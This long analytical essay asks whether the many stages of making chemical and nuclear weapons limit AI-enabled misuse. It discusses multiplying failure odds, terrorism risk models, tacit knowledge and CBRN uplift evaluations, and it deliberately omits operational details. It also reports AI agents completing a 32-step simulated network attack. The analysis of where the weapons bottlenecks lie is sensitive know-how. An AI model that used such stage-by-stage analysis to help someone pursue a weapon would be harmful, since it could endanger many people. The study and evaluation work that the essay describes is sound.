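# Do the many steps of making chemical and nuclear weapons protect against misuse of AI?

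## The argument and the weapons it concerns

Chemical weapons use toxic chemicals to injure or kill. Nuclear weapons split or fuse atomic nuclei, releasing energy that causes damage through blast, heat and radiation. Policy documents usually group the two with biological and radiological weapons under the abbreviation CBRN. Since about 2023, AI companies, governments and weapons specialists have argued about whether AI models such as those behind ChatGPT enable more people to make these weapons by explaining technical subjects to anyone who asks.

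People who think AI adds little or no risk of chemical and nuclear weapons often argue that making a working weapon takes a long series of tasks, every one of which has to succeed. An AI model's advice helps with some of these tasks, mostly the early ones, but does little for the rest. It doesn't supply materials or keep a toxic substance from poisoning the person who handles it. They conclude that someone with an excellent adviser would still fail, only at a later step.

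Bajema and Zarka (2025) make this argument at length in *Revolution or Evolution?*, written for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a non-governmental organisation. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded the work, which included a year of interviews, a workshop and a survey of specialists. Bajema and Zarka write that "successful proliferation requires mastery of all stages, not just one" (proliferation being the spread of these weapons to new owners). They think AI makes existing work more efficient but doesn't remove the main barriers, though they add that this could change quickly, for instance if AI comes to control capable robots.

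### The five stages

Bajema and Zarka divide a weapons effort into five parts. Research and development adds to the makers' knowledge, from basic science to trying out a process. Acquisition means getting the source materials, equipment and facilities. Production increases output from trial amounts to the quantities the makers need. Weaponisation, which includes design, assembly and testing, turns the product into a usable weapon. Delivery means getting the weapon to its target. The five parts form a production chain, so the whole effort fails if any part does.

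The stage with the lowest chance of success is the bottleneck. If a group has a one in a hundred chance of getting through production, its chance of ending up with a weapon is at most one in a hundred, however good its research and simple its delivery.

The stages also call for different people. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley points out that each stage needs its own skills and that fitting the stages together is difficult in itself. She criticizes assessments of new technology because they tend to consider only the design of an agent. She is writing about biological weapons, but her criticism applies to any claim that a model helped build a weapon just because it explained the chemistry.

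These descriptions are deliberately general. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "information hazards" for information that may do harm when shared. Working details about weapons are an obvious case, so no ingredients, methods, quantities, equipment or designs appear here, even where a public source gives them.

### Four claims in one

Length by itself proves nothing. Plenty of long procedures are easy, and people get through them every day. The argument needs the stages to be hard, and hard in ways that advice can't ease. Spelled out, it rests on four claims, any of which could be true while the others are false:

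1. The odds of failure multiply. If each stage can go wrong, the chance of getting through all of them is smaller than the chance of getting through any one.
2. Some skill cannot be written down. Explicit knowledge is whatever people can put into words, figures or formulas. Tacit knowledge is the skill and judgement that they gain by practice and that instructions don't carry.
3. The work endangers and exposes those who do it. Makers can poison themselves, and their purchases, premises and accidents can attract attention.
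4. Essential material is scarce, because it is hard to make or because governments watch over it.

Testing one claim reveals little about the others. If a model could teach every laboratory skill, the claim about tacit knowledge would fail, but uranium would be no easier to get. If a group already had the material it wanted, through theft or a corrupt insider, scarcity would no longer protect anyone from that group. Protection would then depend entirely on the skill required and the chance that something goes wrong or somebody notices.

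The claim about multiplying odds also differs from the other three because it is a rule for combining the obstacles they describe. It supports the sceptics only if AI leaves most of those obstacles unchanged.

### Where chemical and nuclear weapons differ

Bajema and Zarka argue that the main difficulty in making nuclear weapons is the fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium of a kind that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Getting and processing it takes vast resources, large facilities and a great deal of expertise, and they write that AI "cannot produce weapons-usable uranium or plutonium". They describe the underlying science as fairly simple and well documented in the open literature, although the details of actual weapon designs remain secret. A user could therefore learn a good deal of physics from a model and still be hardly any closer to having a weapon.

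Bajema and Zarka name several obstacles to making chemical weapons and don't single one out. Precursors, the chemicals from which other chemicals are made, are difficult to get in large quantities, and governments control some of them because they can be used to make weapons. Working with dangerous substances takes hands-on skill, and makers risk accidental exposure and detection. Civilian and military uses also overlap far more in chemistry than in nuclear technology. They add that existing methods already work for many of the traditional chemical agents, so a maker has little reason to want anything new from an AI model.

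The design of a recent experiment shows how much the chemical and nuclear cases differ. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had volunteers write attack plans for fictional scenarios. The chemical scenario ran from acquisition to use. The nuclear scenario only asked participants to plan how to get hold of nuclear material and move it across a border, with an imaginary budget ten times as large. The nuclear result is therefore about smuggling and does not cover producing or weaponising a nuclear device.

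### Why so much of the evidence is biological

Most of the evidence on these questions concerns biology. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have studied chemical risk less than biological risk, and their report has a section on those two but none on nuclear weapons. One reason is that a contagious disease could kill millions. Another is that directly testing whether AI helps people make a weapon could break national security law or the treaties that ban such weapons, so researchers often use harmless substitutes, such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria.

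Chemistry has only recently started to catch up. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of test questions it developed with input from a US government centre. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes it as one of the first benchmarks to examine whether language models assist with chemistry that has both legitimate and harmful uses.

The finding from biology that written instructions leave things out seems to hold for most kinds of laboratory work, but other findings transfer poorly. Living agents can die or become contaminated between stages, which makes biological work harder in a way that has no close chemical equivalent. But a contagious agent multiplies and spreads by itself, whereas the makers of a chemical weapon must produce the full amount they mean to use. Biological evidence could therefore lead readers to overestimate or underestimate how hard chemical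 weapons are to make.

Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, go further, saying that pandemic risk is "not an adequate proxy" for other threats. They argue that chemical weapons involve different technical steps and so need their own safety tests. Gupta and colleagues' results support this argument. The same model had different effects for different kinds of weapon, and the team concluded that researchers must evaluate each kind separately.

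### Who is asking, and what they gain

The argument also changes with who is using the AI. A lone individual has little money and no colleagues, and relies on publicly available models. An organised group can divide the work and may recruit scientists, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did before it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. A state has laboratories, budgets and secret data. Bajema and Zarka expect advanced states to be the ones that can afford to build their own AI models for weapons research.

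Researchers have focused mostly on the lone individual, which Hersman and Nelson think leaves groups and states "dangerously under-examined". Arnold and Mauroni (2026), sceptics who have worked for years on defence against these weapons or on arms control, make a similar complaint in *Possible Is Not Plausible*. They object that imagined AI-assisted attacks draw attention away from what states are doing now, such as Russia's use of the toxic chemical chloropicrin in Ukraine.

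AI could help these people in two ways. It could bring a novice, meaning someone with little or no training in the relevant science, up to a capability that others already have, or it could help an expert do something that even experts could not do before. Bajema and Zarka call the first effect "uplift" and the second "raising the ceiling". Other writers use uplift more broadly, for whatever a person can do with an AI model beyond what public tools alone allow. Gupta and colleagues define it this way, although their study also concerns non-experts. Under this definition, even an accurate and detailed answer from a model gives no uplift if an ordinary search would have served just as well.

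The word "novice" also needs care. Non-experts in the chemical part of that study had to have passed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject without finishing a degree in it, so they were far from typical of the general public.

The argument from many stages is strongest when applied to novices. An expert chemist already has much of the tacit knowledge that, on this argument, AI fails to supply, and may lack only one or two things that a model can provide. The specialists whom Bajema and Zarka consulted mostly expected AI to help people with existing skill and resources the most. Many of them also said that someone who needs AI for basic technical questions probably couldn't act on the answers. Whether AI mainly helps novices or experts is still debated, according to Bengio and colleagues.

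### The counterargument

The opposing argument is that an AI model is more than a better library, because it can guide a person through the whole process, answering questions as they come up and helping to correct mistakes. It can therefore raise the odds of success at several stages at once, and these improvements multiply along the chain just as failures do.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes this case about biological weapons in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and says that much of it applies to chemical and nuclear ones. He compares the model to technical support: it could guide a person of average ability through a complicated process over weeks or months and help to fix whatever went wrong. By his account, sceptics have already had to abandon their first objection, that everything a model knew was on Google anyway, and later argued that models could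 offer theory but couldn't help a person through the whole process. Amodei writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas of biological work.

A sceptic could accept that figure and still not worry, because doubling a tiny chance leaves it tiny. The disagreement is then about how small the chance was to begin with and how many people will try. Amodei worries about the total risk across millions of people and several years.

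Others dispute the claim about tacit knowledge. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argue that the term covers very different things. They say beginners can learn basic laboratory technique in weeks, while the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years and is a real barrier. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. One of their examples, a Norwegian ultranationalist who made an explosive, comes from chemistry rather than biology. Ouagrham-Gormley answers that a user without the skill can't tell good guidance from bad, and that an AI model's troubleshooting tips only add explicit knowledge.

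The argument also has a nuclear version. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) describes computer simulation, precision manufacturing and specialised engineering, once limited to advanced nuclear-armed states, as increasingly accessible. In its worst case, AI systems rival whole weapon design teams within a few years. The main risk it identifies is that secret programmes may become harder to detect, which bears on the claim about exposure. But better design doesn't supply the fissile material, so the claim about scarcity needs a separate answer.

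Amodei's last point is that AI could give the skill to cause mass death to people who want to cause it. Today those people mostly lack the skill, and the people who have it are mostly educated and settled, with a lot to lose. Bajema and Zarka reply that intent still decides whether anyone acts, and that most attackers prefer conventional weapons, which are easier to get and to control. Amodei takes this kind of objection more seriously than any other, and grants that many violent people may lack the patience for months of careful work. But Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection", because even if the motive is very rare, it takes only one person who has it. That reply is strongest for a contagious disease, where a single successful attack could kill millions, and weaker for a chemical weapon, whose harm doesn't spread from one victim to the next in that way.

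## How the odds of failure multiply, and when they do not

To find the chance that a whole production chain succeeds, multiply the chances of its stages:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × pₙ

P is the chance of getting a usable weapon, n is the number of stages, and each p is the chance of completing one stage for someone who has completed all the earlier ones. With that last condition, the formula is exact, and mathematicians call it the chain rule of probability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for danger thresholds that all AI companies could share, stresses the importance of this condition. The stages don't have to be independent of one another, as long as each p takes account of what came before.

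The product is very sensitive to how hard the steps are, and more so the more of them there are:

| Chance at each step | Five steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 0.4% | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| 50% | 3% | 1 in a million |
| 80% | 33% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |

A long chain of hard steps is therefore excellent protection, but that protection weakens quickly if every step gets easier. Raising the chance of success at each of twenty steps from 50% to 80% makes overall success about 12,000 times as likely. But a large increase can still leave success very unlikely. Going from 50% to 60% at every step makes overall success 38 times as likely, and the chance is still only one in 27,000.

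Anterola and colleagues collect results from a computer security test in which AI agents attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. None of the models they list from before April 2026 ever finished the attack. That month OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later finished it in six of ten. If all 32 steps were equally hard, those results would correspond to success rates of about 95% and 98% per step, so a difference of a few percentage points at each step separates a model that usually fails from one that usually succeeds. Ten runs is a small sample (the true rate behind two successes in ten could be anywhere from 3% to 56%), and an agent attacking a network needs no materials and runs no risk of poisoning itself. But the test does show that a long chain of steps doesn't protect against an attack once nearly every step is easy.

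### When one stage stays hard

If nineteen steps each have even odds of success and the twentieth has a 0.1% chance, the overall chance is about one in 500 million. If an adviser makes the first nineteen certain, the overall chance rises by a factor of about half a million, to 0.1%, but it can't rise further unless the twentieth step becomes easier. This is the sceptics' best case, and the scarcity of fissile material is the real obstacle that most resembles that twentieth step.

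The help still makes a difference. Because the chances of success at each stage multiply, doubling the chance at any stage doubles the overall chance, however hard or easy that stage was. But easy stages have little room to improve. A 90% chance can rise by at most a ninth, while a 1% chance can rise a hundredfold. So a sceptic can establish that the help is small by showing that AI helps only with stages that were already easy. Showing only that AI can't help with the hardest stage establishes that there is a ceiling on the overall chance, and the sceptic still has to show how low it is.

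### Twenty hurdles or three

Specialists in nuclear terrorism were debating this multiplication long before people worried about chatbots. The political scientist John Mueller argued that it works against terrorists in *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology. He observes that people who warn of a terrorist bomb tend to say that overcoming each obstacle is "not impossible". He is willing to grant that, but points out that a group has to overcome all the obstacles in sequence.

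Mueller lists twenty obstacles along the route he considers most likely to work, from getting the material to setting off the weapon. He first assumes the terrorists have a 50% chance of overcoming each one, which he says deliberately and heavily favours them. An attempt then has less than a one in a million chance of succeeding. If the chance at each obstacle is one in three, which he finds somewhat more realistic, the chance of success falls to less than one in three billion.

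Neither number comes from data. Mueller picks a round figure for the odds, for the sake of argument, and applies it to every obstacle. He also chose the count of twenty, which matters as much as the odds. If a stage that a group has an even chance of passing is redescribed as four smaller tasks, each task must have a chance of about 84% for the stage to stay at 50%. Giving each task even odds instead cuts the group's chance of passing the stage to about 6%, though the stage itself has not changed. Even odds may sound generous for one obstacle but may not be for twenty in a row, since a group that has passed the first fifteen has presumably shown that it is good at this.

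Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, uses far fewer factors. In the model he presents in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006), a group must do three things: obtain a weapon or the material for one, turn it into something that works, and deliver and detonate it. His example values multiply to a 5.6% chance of success per attempt, equivalent to three steps at about 38% each. Bunn's typical step is therefore less likely to succeed than Mueller's generous one, but his overall probability is more than 50,000 times as high.

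Dividing Mueller's twenty obstacles into three equal parts shows where he and Bunn disagree. Even on Mueller's generous figures, a group has about a 1% chance of getting through each part, while Bunn puts its chance at a comparable stage somewhere near 40%. A reader can at least begin to look for evidence about that difference, which is hard to do with "one in a million".

### Counting the attempts

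Bunn also asks how often anybody tries, which Mueller's calculation leaves out. If every attempt has the same chance P of success, and there are A attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − P)ᴬ

Bunn supposes that two groups in the world have the intention and at least some of the ability, and that each has a 30% chance of making a serious attempt in a given year, for an average of 0.6 attempts a year. If P, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 5.6%, the formula gives a risk of a nuclear terrorist attack somewhere in the world of about 3.4% a year and 29% over ten years. Halving both the chance of obtaining the weapon or material and the chance of making it work cuts P to a quarter of that value and the ten-year risk to about 8%.

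Bunn describes his inputs as one plausible set, invites readers who disagree to use their own, and writes that nobody can calculate the risk reliably. He cites estimates by informed observers that put the risk over the coming decade anywhere from 1% to 50%. He also notes that the choice of model usually adds far more uncertainty than the inputs do, and the contrast with Mueller supports this.

Bunn's figure for attempts is higher than the known cases suggest. He counts between three and six known attempts over fifteen years. If there were no others, each group's chance of trying was about 10 to 20% a year, and his formula then gives between 11% and 21% for a decade. He reaches his yearly figure of 30% by allowing for attempts that nobody detected. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a specialist blog, praised the calculation as detailed and plausible but would have put the yearly risk ten times lower,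 because fissile material is so difficult to get.

No terrorist group has set off a nuclear weapon in the twenty years since Bunn's article, but this is only weak evidence against his estimate. At his estimate of 3.4% a year, there is an even chance of twenty years without an attack. At Mueller's odds, it is practically certain. The attack-free period is therefore about twice as likely under Mueller's estimate as under Bunn's, which is a small difference given that the estimates themselves differ by a factor of tens of thousands.

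The risk may also have changed in the meantime. *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) describes six years of international summits, ending in 2016, during which states spent billions of dollars on nuclear security.

Downes and Hobbs doubt that numbers belong in this debate. They found published estimates that differ by up to nine orders of magnitude, from one in three billion to more than one in two. (They treat the low figure, Mueller's, as a yearly probability, although he gives it per attempt.) Insurers can calculate the risk that young men will crash their cars because they have records of many crashes, but for nuclear terrorism there is only fragmentary evidence about parts of the problem. Downes and Hobbs point out, and Bunn acknowledges, that the record for one of his inputs consists of two groups, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, neither of which got what it wanted.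 They class nuclear terrorism, along with an invasion by hostile aliens, as a "virtual risk", one for which the data are too poor for anyone to attach a meaningful probability.

That seems right about the totals. Downes and Hobbs still think the models are useful for finding out where people disagree and what research might help. Bunn would probably not object, since he offers his own model partly to make assumptions explicit.

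### Small changes at every stage

The same arithmetic can guide people who want to stop an attack. In 1984 the Irish Republican Army failed to kill the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, and announced that it needed to be lucky only once, whereas she would need to be lucky always. Michael Levi, who wrote *On Nuclear Terrorism*, thinks nuclear plotters are the ones who need to be lucky always. The Wilson Center's *Book Launch*, an account of a talk he gave, summarises his argument that plotters have to succeed at every stage, while defenders only have to stop them at one.

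So no single defence has to be very good. A plot with five stages and an 80% chance of success at each succeeds 33% of the time. If modest defences lower the chance at every stage to 70%, the plot succeeds 17% of the time, about half as often.

In *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, a review of Levi's book, Potter explains that Levi expects imperfect defences to deter some groups from trying at all. Many terrorist organisations are cautious in their methods, and their members may be willing to die, but not in an operation that fails. Levi compares them with drug smugglers. By official estimates, between 35% and 70% of the cocaine that left South America for the United States in 2004 arrived. A smuggler who sends many shipments can accept such losses, but someone with a single small supply of nuclear material might not want to risk it at similar odds.

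Potter finds Levi's general approach sensible but incomplete. Levi wants governments to plan for realistic plots as well as the worst imaginable one, but he never defines a realistic plot, and Potter warns against neglecting the worst case entirely. This gap matters a good deal for AI because only one group has to succeed, and a chain of stages may protect well against the average group but poorly against the most capable one.

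Levi's argument also works in reverse, so both sides in the AI debate can appeal to it. If defences that lower a plotter's chance of success by ten percentage points at each of five stages halve the risk, then a tool that raises the chance at each stage from 80% to 90% increases the overall chance from 33% to 59%. The tool would not have to solve any stage to have this effect. The claim that an AI model is more dangerous when it helps through the whole process than when it answers single questions rests on this arithmetic. The sceptics' best reply is that the tool has to raise the odds at every stage, including those where advice helps little.

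### Where the simple product goes wrong

Multiplying the steps' chances of success assumes that one group tries one path once, and that the result is all or nothing. Real efforts differ from this in several ways, most of which make success more likely than the product suggests.

#### Alternative routes

A stage may have more than one way through it. If a group can try several routes, and failing on one doesn't affect its chances on the next, its chance of passing the stage is:

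p = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₘ)

Each r is the chance that one route works. The formula multiplies the chances of failure because the group fails the stage only if every route fails. Three routes with a 20% chance each give the stage a 49% chance of success, and ten routes with a 0.1% chance each give it about 1%. Anterola and colleagues apply this to two of the stages in a biological chain. They note that the result is always at least as high as the chance of the best single route, so anyone who treats such a stage as if it had only one route will underestimate the risk.

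Bunn instead assumes that in each attempt a group commits to one of four ways of getting a weapon or its material, and he averages over the four. His average can be at most the chance of success on the best route, while the formula above gives at least that chance. Which method is right depends on whether a group that has failed once still has the money, people and secrecy to try another route. Routes also tend to fail together if they all need the same scarce material or if one failure alerts the police, and the formula then gives too high an answer.

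#### Repeated tries

Much the same formula covers a group that repeats a step until it works. With k independent tries at a chance of p each, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If each try has a 50% chance, a group has about one chance in a million of completing twenty steps with a single try at each. With two tries per step the chance is about 0.3%, and with three it is about 7%. Anyone who quotes odds for a step therefore needs to say whether they are for one try or for the whole step. Mueller speaks of the chance of "overcoming" an obstacle, which suggests the whole step. If so, allowing for more tries would count them twice.

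A group with unlimited tries could get through almost any step, but each try uses up time and materials, and some failures end the whole effort. Suppose each try has a 10% chance of working and a 10% chance of ending the effort through an accident or an arrest, and that otherwise the group can try again. Even with no limit on the number of tries, its chance of getting through the step is 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or one half. If an adviser doubles the chance of success per try to 20%, the overall chance becomes 20 ÷ (20 + 10), or two thirds. It rises by only a third because each try still carries the same 10% risk of ending the effort.

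Amodei describes AI as technical support that helps a person fix whatever has gone wrong. If he is right, AI makes each new try better than the last. It would then help most at steps where the makers can learn from a failure and lose little by it, and least at steps where a single mistake ends the attempt.

#### Competence that carries over

In a hypothetical case, 100 groups attempt a project with five stages. Ten groups are skilled and have a 90% chance of passing each stage, while the other 90 have a 10% chance. On average, nearly six groups finish. An observer who saw only the first stage, which 18 groups pass, might assume an 18% pass rate at every stage. Multiplying that rate across five stages gives each group about a one in 5,300 chance of finishing, so the observer would expect none of the 100 to finish. This estimate is too low by a factor of about 300 because the early stages remove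 most of the unskilled groups. Half of the groups that reach the second stage are skilled, and so are nine in ten of those that reach the third.

The observer misapplied the chain rule by using the average chance for everyone at each stage instead of the chance among those who passed the earlier stages. Anterola and colleagues guard against this error by setting separate odds for each type of attacker, so the odds at every stage already reflect the team's skill.

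How far skill at one stage carries over to the next is an empirical question, and sceptics have some reason to doubt that it carries far. Levi complains that analysts credit terrorists with almost superhuman abilities, assuming that a group that succeeds in one area will also master the next, quite different one. Ouagrham-Gormley's point that each stage needs its own skills supports him. A group may also reach the later stages poorer and more exposed than when it began, so its odds get worse as it goes on.

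AI could strengthen the correlation between success at one stage and success at the others. A user who gets a capable model to cooperate has its help at every stage, while a user whose model refuses has no help at any of them. The average benefit across all users could then be small even if a few benefit a great deal, and because the odds of success at each stage are multiplied together, those few would account for most of the danger.

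#### Many attempts, and more of them

If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, about 700,000 independent attempts give an even chance of at least one success. If the chance is 0.1%, it takes about 700. A bottleneck that looks secure against any one person may therefore not be secure against a large number of people, which is why Amodei worries about millions of people over several years. But very few of those people would ever start. In Bunn's example, there are 0.6 serious nuclear attempts a year worldwide.

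Risk accumulates over years as it does over attempts. An essay by Graham Allison for NDU Press (2018) uses the investor Warren Buffett's reasoning to show that a 10% risk every year makes an attack almost certain within fifty years. Buffett forbade his companies to insure against nuclear terrorism. If the yearly risk is small enough, the accumulated risk can also stay small. Mueller quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calculated that a yearly risk of one in 100,000 becomes one in 5,000 over twenty years and did not find this comforting. Mueller answers that people already tolerate the possibility of unlikely catastrophes. For example, British submarines could kill millions of Americans at any time, but hardly any Americans worry about it.

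The number of attempts may also depend on the chance of success. Bunn expects a group to be more inclined to try if it thinks it will succeed, and Levi's hope of discouraging plotters rests on the same idea. Both were writing about defences, but their reasoning should apply to AI as well. If a model makes a weapon seem achievable, more people may start work on one, even if the model has barely changed their real chances. Most of them would fail, perhaps after hurting themselves or others.

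The best attempt to measure all of this together is a study of computer crime, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). It splits the risk into four factors: how many attackers there are, how often each one attacks, how likely an attack is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. The researchers built nine scenarios, from simple fraud to attacks on infrastructure. With help from security experts and from language models playing the part of experts, they estimated how AI changes each factor. The AI systems available at the time raised the total risk in seven of the nine scenarios. All four factors contributed, in proportions that varied by scenario.

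The argument from many stages concerns only the third factor, the odds that an attempt succeeds. It could be right and still miss an increase in risk from the other three. It is uncertain how much of this applies to weapons, because AI can launch thousands of cyberattacks at little cost, whereas each chemical or nuclear attempt needs people and materials. Even for computer crime, where there is plenty of data, the experts whom Murray and colleagues consulted disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts, and about the damage, than about the odds of success. Those odds may well be the easiest factor to estimate, although people have argued over them most.

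#### Partial success

Multiplying the odds of success at each stage also ignores the harm a partial success can do. A crude or incomplete weapon can kill people, as Aum Shinrikyo's did in Tokyo. To allow for this, an analyst can list the possible outcomes, multiply the chance of each by the harm it would do, and add up the results. Suppose an attempt has a 1% chance of fully succeeding and doing 1,000 units of harm, and a 10% chance of partly succeeding and doing 50. The expected harm is 15 units, 10 from full success and 5 from partial success, so counting only full success would leave out a third of it.

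The threshold an analyst sets for a successful attack therefore affects how protective the chain appears. Anterola and colleagues note this about their own proposal, which covers mass-casualty attacks, whereas California's law on advanced AI applies from just over fifty deaths in a single incident. Reaching the lower figure takes less, so an attacker is more likely to succeed at some stages and the chain protects less. This correction matters more for chemical weapons than for nuclear ones, because a group that never gets fissile material cannot cause even a partial nuclear explosion.

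### A chain that nobody can test

Anterola and colleagues try to put most of these corrections into a single model. They describe a biological attack as a chain of six stages, with odds of success that depend on the attacker and alternative routes where they think such routes exist. In the model, AI raises the odds at particular stages. The model's structure supports the sceptics, because even very large gains at the stages that depend on information may do little to raise the overall odds while the physical and hands-on stages remain very unlikely to succeed.

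But they don't think anyone should rely on that for long. They cite laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design as signs that today's physical obstacles may become problems of information, which AI is much better at helping with. They think the hard stages hold for now but are eroding faster than a fixed chain implies. They call the comfort people draw from the weakest link "a monitored, time-limited assumption", but the monitoring is patchy. Most existing tests cover the early stages, and none of the indicators they examined deals specifically with delivery.

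The model can't measure how large the risk is. Anterola and colleagues give no values for the number of attempts or the harm, and they have no measured odds for the stages. In computer security, an analyst can correct a wrong guess using records of real break-ins and tests like the one with 32 steps. But sophisticated biological attacks in modern times are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, and nobody has observed a full chain succeeding. Experts can estimate the odds for each stage, and careful interviewing can improve their estimates, but there are no outcomes to check them against.

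The right formula also depends on two open questions about the structure. The first is whether experts who estimate the odds stage by stage allow for skill carrying over from one stage to the next. The second is whether the stages with alternative routes have enough of them to matter. Anterola and colleagues expect the answers to depend on who the attacker is.

For the same reason, they don't propose a working alarm and can only specify what one would look like. Experts would estimate how much AI improves the odds at each stage, with a range for their uncertainty, and a computer would combine the estimates many thousands of times. The alarm would go off if the chance of completing the chain rose by more than a multiple fixed in advance, such as a doubling, and if the gains came at the bottleneck stages rather than at those where AI already helps a great deal. The estimates for the bottleneck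 stages would decide the result, and nobody has produced them yet.

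## Hands-on skill, and whether AI or automation can replace it

Sceptics often expect the bottleneck stages to stay hard because those stages depend on skill that no adviser can put into words. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in Britain, whose book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can ride a bicycle, for example, but few can explain how they do it. Polanyi was thinking about government planning of science, not about weapons. According to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Polanyi wanted to stop such planning. He argued that only working scientists had the knowledge that research requires, so officials could never run it well.

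The sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi later applied the idea to nuclear weapons. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The difference between "has not been" and "cannot be" matters greatly for AI. A model may be able to work out what nobody has written down yet, or somebody may publish it later, but more text will not help with knowledge that cannot be written down. Much of the dispute about AI is over how much laboratory skill could be written down.

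### Copying a laser

In the summer of 1971, the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced the year before. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and anybody who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. But Collins (1974) reports in *The TEA Set* that nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, although plenty were available by then and several people had tried.

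Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff moves. Even after a visit, the first attempt often failed. One group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get the copy to work and gave up.

Some of the trouble came from deliberate secrecy. Rival laboratories answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and a member of the Canadian team told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove you have done something but never enough to let others do it. But the builders also didn't know which features of their own lasers mattered. One laboratory failed to machine a part to the precision it thought necessary, yet rougher versions worked for two others, one of which filed the part roughly into shape while the other used lengths of banister rail.

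Collins described one of the missing details half a century later in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). A certain wire had to be short. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold a heavy component close to where the wire ended. People who had only a circuit diagram naturally put the component on the bench, which made the wire too long. Trained physicists failed because they didn't know this detail, though it can be explained in one sentence.

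The laser study supports a weaker conclusion than the one Collins drew from it. He argued that all knowledge, however pure, rests partly on tacit rules that may be impossible to formulate even in principle. But he observed only that the articles of the time left out things that builders needed to know. He did not rule out that a laboratory might one day succeed from published sources. He also mentions a later article detailed enough to list manufacturers' part numbers, though an American laboratory that decided to follow it still began by telephoning the authors.

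Some of what laboratories learn from each other is hard to put in writing. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. For about twenty years, physicists in Moscow had reported results that nobody in the West could match. A team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian colleague then spent a week in Glasgow, but the team still could not match the Moscow results. The team succeeded only after he returned in 1999 and worked with them for another week.

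The leader of the Glasgow team said that the main thing they had learned was patience. They were used to accepting a figure after a morning of consistent results, while their Russian colleague would make tiny changes for days. Although anyone could have told them to be patient, Collins thinks they persisted through months of failure because they had watched him work carefully and believed his results. This kind of trust matters less for established weapons, because everyone already knows they work.

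Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that people pick up by working side by side. The last column applies his definitions to chatbots, which came long after he wrote.

| Kind of knowledge | What it means | Could an AI model supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Experts keep it back, or journals have no room for it | Yes, if someone has written it down elsewhere |
| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't think to mention it and the learner doesn't think to ask | Often, if the model raises the right questions |
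| Ostensive | People have to be shown it | Partly, with pictures or a camera |
| Unrecognised | A habit matters, but nobody has noticed that it does | Only if research or data bring it to light |
| Uncognizable | People can do it but cannot explain how, as with speaking grammatically | No, if it comes only with practice and imitation |

In the sapphire case, Collins found none of the last kind. The two teams already shared the general habits of experimental physics, so the visitor mostly brought knowledge of the other kinds. Similarly, a trained scientist using AI should mainly need the kinds of knowledge that a model has some chance of supplying, while a complete beginner may also lack the practised abilities on which the other kinds depend.

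### Uninventing the bomb

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used this idea to argue that, contrary to the common view, nuclear weapons could in a qualified sense be uninvented if countries stopped designing them and the designers died without training successors. The physics would survive in textbooks, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to go through something like the original process of invention.

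Their evidence came from history and from interviews with American weapons designers. Mackenzie and Spinardi's shorter newspaper account, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, describes how one physicist advised another not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually had several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. The Soviet Union obtained a detailed description of an American bomb from a spy. Soviet scientists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, but they took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American project.

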